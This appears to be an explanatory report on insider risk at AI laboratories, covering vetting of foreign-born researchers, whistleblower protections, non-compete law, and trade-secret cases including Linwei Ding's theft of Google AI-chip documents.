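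But American AI depends on people born elsewhere. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at the 2022 NeurIPS conference and found that 38% of the top researchers working at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Excluding foreign-born researchers would slow American laboratories and might send some of the best to their rivals. It would also often be unlawful. Federal law bars most employers from rejecting people because of national origin, and it protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from rejection over citizenship status. The exceptions mostly cover jobs where a law, an executive order or a government contract imposes the restriction.

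From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that focused on China. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of its cases in 2021 and found that only 19 included a charge of trade secret theft or economic espionage. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, a year after his arrest. When the department ended the programme, it said that the name had fed a harmful perception of bias, though it defended the prosecutors' motives. A later survey of scientists of Chinese descent in the United States found that many were afraid and had considered leaving.

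Citizenship is a weak test of trustworthiness, and so is seniority. Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen were American citizens with clearances, and both spied for years. Montes was the Defense Intelligence Agency's senior analyst on Cuba, the country she spied for.

A fairer and probably more effective policy would match the depth of vetting to what a person can access, with the same questions for everyone at that level, including executives. It would also give staff a way to report an approach by a foreign government without risking their job or visa. People under pressure are more likely to come forward if the company has not already treated them as suspects.

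### Whistleblowing, leaking and theft

Monitoring designed to catch thieves can also catch people trying to warn others. A thief takes information to benefit themselves or a rival. A leaker discloses it without permission, often to a journalist and sometimes for good reasons. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger in a way the law protects. All three could open the same document, and the access log would look the same.

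Press leaks vary widely in what they reveal. In May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a Google researcher's memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open models. The memo embarrassed Google and showed competitors some of its internal debate, but revealed little about how to build anything. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's chatbot rules, which had permitted romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. That leak exposed a danger to the public without revealing any valuable technique, but it still broke confidentiality.

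Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in April 2024 is harder to classify. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo calling the company's security inadequate against foreign spies, and that he had shared it with board members after a serious security incident. He received a formal warning for this. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking. He said the leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company told him the security memo was why he was fired rather than warned.

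An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* that his security concerns did not lead to his departure, and disputed his description of the company's security. Both sides agree that he raised concerns with the board, but no court or independent investigator has decided why he lost his job. He stayed within the company's own hierarchy when he went to the board, but an employer could reasonably forbid sending a document to outsiders, even if its contents were harmless.

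In a similar dispute in October 2026, OpenAI parted with three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company accused them of "breaking the trust essential to our work". It has not disclosed what they shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether the information was of any public interest.

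### How confidentiality rules deter warnings

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for life and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox published the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released former staff from them. Two months later, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that other OpenAI contracts discouraged staff from contacting regulators. Threatening to take earned shares can silence people even if no court would enforce the agreement, because few employees will risk most of their savings to challenge it.

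In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and many risks from AI were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed.

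That last request is the hardest for a security team to accept, because the employee would judge whether the other routes had failed. But the signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets. A warning seldom needs technical detail, and someone can report that a company skipped a safety test without revealing how it trained the model.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 met some of these demands. It protects employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief directors and officers at least quarterly. If an employee shows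 that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

SB 53 has large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly concerns illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't cover contractors, or disclosures to journalists or safety organisations, so it would probably not protect someone who did what OpenAI accuses the three researchers of doing.

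Federal law gives some protection to people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would go further but has not become law. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or serious dangers, whether or not anyone had broken a law, and would stop employers from using contracts to take those rights away.

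The European Union goes furthest in protecting public disclosure. Its whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, can protect a person who goes to the press if official channels fail to act or the danger is imminent.

### What a reporting channel needs

Reporting channels are of little use if nobody acts on the reports. In *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, five people described repeated warnings to OpenAI's leaders and board, some from before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Staff had complained that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many unrelated projects. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security and keeps its most sensitive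 work in separate, restricted stores. One of the sources said that an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026. The sources are anonymous, but by their account employees tried to prevent theft and felt ignored.

Reports of possible dangers should go to someone outside the reporter's chain of command who has enough technical knowledge to judge them and enough authority to stop a project. That person should answer by a fixed date and keep a record that executives cannot delete. Contractors and testers also need to be able to report to this person. Contracts should state in plain language which disclosures to regulators are always allowed, because people who are unsure will usually stay silent. Compartmentalisation makes these measures more important, since fewer people can see any given danger.

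Staff will find it difficult to report concerns anonymously at a company that logs every document they open. If a report quotes a file that only six people have read, a security investigator could identify the author in minutes. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the reporting channel's records away from the insider-threat team and by requiring approval from an independent lawyer or board member before anyone searches the logs for the source of a report. Investigators could still pursue a real theft, but they would first have to explain to that person why they believed a theft had occurred.

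## Departures, lawsuits and prosecutions

Once a researcher resigns, the company can no longer limit their access or see what they do, so it has to rely on the law. For most frontier developers that means California law, which gives people unusual freedom to change jobs.

### What a departing researcher may take

A non-compete agreement bars someone from working for a competitor for a period after they leave. California has treated almost all such agreements as void since 1872. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since 2024 the law has explicitly covered agreements signed in other states. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide, but a Texas judge set its rule aside in August 2024 and the agency dropped its appeal a year later.

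In some other states, employers can use the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine to ask a court to block a former employee from taking a job they could hardly do without using the old employer's secrets. A federal appeals court applied it in *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995) and kept a manager out of a rival drinks company for several months. California's Court of Appeal rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it would impose a non-compete that the employee had never signed.

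A researcher who leaves a company may take their skills, experience and general knowledge of the field. They may not take files, or use or disclose a specific secret, even one they carry only in memory. For example, someone who has learned that careful data filtering improves a model can apply that lesson anywhere, but the exact filters and data proportions their former employer used in training may well be a secret. Many cases fall between these two. Most lawsuits are about files because a company can often prove what someone downloaded but rarely what they remembered.

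### The argument over mobility

Research mostly supports California's rule. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that it helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because know-how spread between firms as engineers moved. But the two regions differed in many other ways, so later researchers studied places where the law had changed. Michigan accidentally repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that Michigan inventors then changed employers about 8% less, relative to inventors in states that still did not enforce non-competes. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) compared changes across many states and estimated that a typical increase in enforceability reduced patenting by 16% to 19% over ten years.

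However, patents are a poor measure of what worries a frontier developer. These studies did not examine whether the knowledge that spread was dangerous or whether it reached a rival state. Knowledge has certainly spread in AI. All eight inventors of the transformer had left Google by 2023, and most of them founded or joined start-ups. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, went to ByteDance in 2025 to lead AI research. Nobody has shown that any of these people took secrets unlawfully, and Google had published the transformer itself. But experienced researchers also know which experiments failed. Papers seldom report this, and knowing it saves a new employer a lot of time.

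Job mobility also helps safety, because staff who distrust their employer's handling of risk can work elsewhere. Paid leave is a possible compromise. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some British staff to non-competes of up to a year while continuing to pay them. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, the best method available when someone left would, a year later, need about 2.8 times as much computing power as the new best one. Paid leave is a reasonable way to keep the few people who know a company's most valuable unreleased methods away from rivals for a while. It would be a bad rule for the whole industry, and California employers cannot impose it on anyone.

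### What a company or prosecutor must prove

A company can sue under state law or the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and must show that its claims are more likely true than not. Prosecutors use the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 and must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

Companies that sue and prosecutors must both first show that a trade secret existed. The information must be valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot easily work it out, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it. Unreleased model weights should qualify, but a published training method does not. Competitors may also discover a secret method independently or reverse-engineer it from a product they obtained lawfully. Protective measures need not be perfect, but a company that gives everyone access to everything weakens its case, so restricting access has a legal benefit as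 well as a practical one.

In a civil suit, the company must then show that someone acquired the secret improperly, or disclosed or used it without consent. Criminal theft under § 1832 requires that the person knowingly took the secret without permission, intended it to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone used the secret.

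Economic espionage under § 1831 requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, an organisation it controls or its agent. Judge Vince Chhabria explained this test when he refused to dismiss charges against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), he ruled that a foreign government did not have to sponsor the theft or receive the secrets, and that the benefit could be strategic or reputational. But he also distinguished the Chinese government from China as a country, so someone who hopes to help Chinese industry, or to make money from a Chinese subsidy, does not necessarily intend to benefit the government.

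### The Linwei Ding case

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres that train its AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying documents in May 2022. He pasted their contents into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. By the following spring he had taken 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors argued that 105 of them contained trade secrets about Google's AI chips, the software that coordinates thousands of those chips, and its networking hardware.

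Google used software to monitor certain transfers out of its network and logged staff uploads. The indictment states that Ding's method helped him avoid immediate detection but does not explain how. The pasted text probably no longer carried the labels or file history that the software checked, and an upload to Google's own cloud service may have looked routine.

He was also working for two Chinese companies without Google's knowledge. In June 2022 a start-up called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He spent the next winter in China, where he met investors on its behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and in a document he circulated that November he proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

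Google first noticed a problem on or after 2 December 2023, when Ding, while in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier uploads. Meanwhile a colleague, whom Bloomberg Government identifies as a former intern, was scanning Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as if Ding was in California. Ding then booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned on 26 December.

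Three days later Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It cut off his access, searched his old activity logs and found the uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier. The FBI searched his home the day before his flight. Google already had the evidence in its logs when he signed the deletion statement, and searching them then would have exposed him three weeks sooner.

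Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of theft in March 2024. In February 2025, the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* announced an expanded case with seven counts of theft and seven of espionage. The defence argued at trial that Google had not protected the documents properly, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. It also argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* includes an FBI official's statement that this was the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

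That description is out of date. In June Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts.

His main reason was that the uploads prosecutors had presented as the theft ended in spring 2023, while the evidence of dealings with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. Prosecutors argued that Ding had planned such partnerships from the start. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that Chhabria called it a "real stretch" at a hearing to infer Ding's intent from what he did months later. Ding had also downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he did have contacts with state bodies. But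 Chhabria doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen was a new theft, and said prosecutors had not presented it to the jury as one.

Chhabria also found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues had government ties or that Ding meant to give secrets to an official. The judge wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

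Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller also reported a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000.

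The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage convictions reinstated, which an appeals court could do without a new trial because a jury has already returned guilty verdicts. Ding is appealing his theft convictions.

The government has also acted outside the courts. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan; the start-up programme MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake; and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The legal basis was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which targets foreign organisations that take part in, support or benefit from significant trade secret theft, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the five or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds (China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities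 Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)). China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sanctions may make Chinese investors more careful about founders who arrive from American laboratories, but they will hardly hurt a fund that needs no American money.

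Prosecutors have lost other economic espionage cases. A judge acquitted the Chinese state-owned chipmaker Fujian Jinhua after a trial without a jury, the Daily Journal reported. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its 15-year-old case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company (Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026)). Convictions are possible when the link to a government is direct. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to obtain American jet-engine secrets, was sentenced to 20 years in prison in 2022. An engineer who steals first and looks for state customers later is much harder to convict of espionage, though the damage to the employer may be just as great.

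### Earlier thefts of self-driving technology

Two cases from the self-driving car industry resemble Ding's. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving project (later Waymo), left in January 2016 and founded a company that Uber soon bought. Xiaolang Zhang worked on Apple's secret car project and resigned in 2018 to join the Chinese carmaker Xpeng.

| | Levandowski (Google) | Zhang (Apple) | Ding (Google) |
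| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What he took | About 14,000 files; his guilty plea covered one internal progress document | Circuit designs, other files and some hardware | 1,255 documents on AI chips and data centres |
| What exposed him | A supplier mistakenly emailed Waymo a drawing of an Uber circuit board | A manager found his resignation suspicious and Apple checked its logs and cameras | Google learned of his investor presentation in Beijing |
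| Outcome | Guilty plea to one of 33 counts | Guilty plea to one count | Jury conviction; seven theft counts stand |
| Penalty | 18 months, $95,000 fine, about $756,000 restitution | 120 days, according to press reports, and about $147,000 restitution | One day short of a year, nearly $190,000 restitution |

President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he had served any of the 18-month sentence reported in the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Federal agents arrested Zhang at San Jose airport as he was about to fly to China.

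In all three cases, a tip or a person's suspicion led the company to examine closely records it already had. A company would learn more by reviewing the logs of every departing employee with sensitive access than by waiting for tips or suspicion. None of the three men served a long sentence, although Ding and Levandowski had held some of their employer's most valuable technology.

### Lawsuits between AI companies

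Most disputes over departing staff never reach a criminal court. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in San Francisco, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot to a personal device shortly before resigning, after selling about $7 million of company stock and accepting a job at OpenAI. It also alleged that he had renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying, and that he had admitted taking material. In September Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary order barring him from generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor. California's ban on non-competes did not prevent the order, because xAI had offered evidence of copied files rather than relying only on what Li knew.

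xAI then sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff to get at secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026, with permission to file a revised one, because xAI had not described conduct by OpenAI itself that would amount to misappropriation. No court had by then decided whether Li stole anything, so the claims against him were still allegations. The ruling shows how far apart the two kinds of claim are. A company can often trace a download to its former employee, but it cannot see inside the rival that hired them.

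Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that former Apple staff, including OpenAI's chief hardware officer, Tang Tan, had taken hardware secrets. OpenAI disputes this. *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 14 October OpenAI accused an unnamed former employee, who had come from Apple and stayed six months, of sending more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts, some of them on his last day. OpenAI also alleged that he presented its product plans to senior Apple leaders after returning there.

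Apple denies the claims. Its lawyers told OpenAI in a letter dated 12 October that the phone numbers OpenAI had cited did not match the employee's work number. Apple also said it had found no OpenAI files on its servers, and that OpenAI went to court instead of replying to the letter. OpenAI has not filed a counterclaim and asked only for time to investigate. The secrets at issue concern consumer hardware rather than AI models, but the same engineers could as easily have taken training methods to a new employer.

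### What courts can and cannot do

Courts can act quickly when a company has evidence. On the day OpenAI made its accusation, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial. OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, and to let specialists make forensic copies of the devices of 14 staff who may hold Apple data. The copies preserve evidence and can show where files went. The trial will probably not start until October 2027, and AI changes so quickly that an early order may matter more than the verdict.

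Lawsuits can also make the new employer careful. Uber settled with Waymo in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, more than a thousand times what Ding must repay. A company that could lose that much has good reason to forbid recruits from bringing files from their old employers and to check that they haven't brought any.

Deterring individuals is harder. Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence, and Ding copied files for about a year before anyone at Google noticed. The United States also has no extradition treaty with China, so US courts probably can't try a thief who flees there.

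Courts cannot reliably recover every copy of a file. A judge can order someone to hand over all copies, but investigators can examine only the devices and accounts they know about, and Ding's false deletion statement shows that a signed assurance is weak evidence that the copies are gone. Once someone has posted weights publicly, as happened with LLaMA, a court order comes too late to contain them.

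A method that an employee has learned is even harder to take back. A court can forbid a competitor to use it, but the finished model may show no trace of how engineers trained it, and the competitor can claim that its own staff had the same idea. To test that claim, the owner needs access to the competitor's code and experiment records. A judge in San Francisco can order a Californian company to produce them, but has little power over a laboratory in Beijing.
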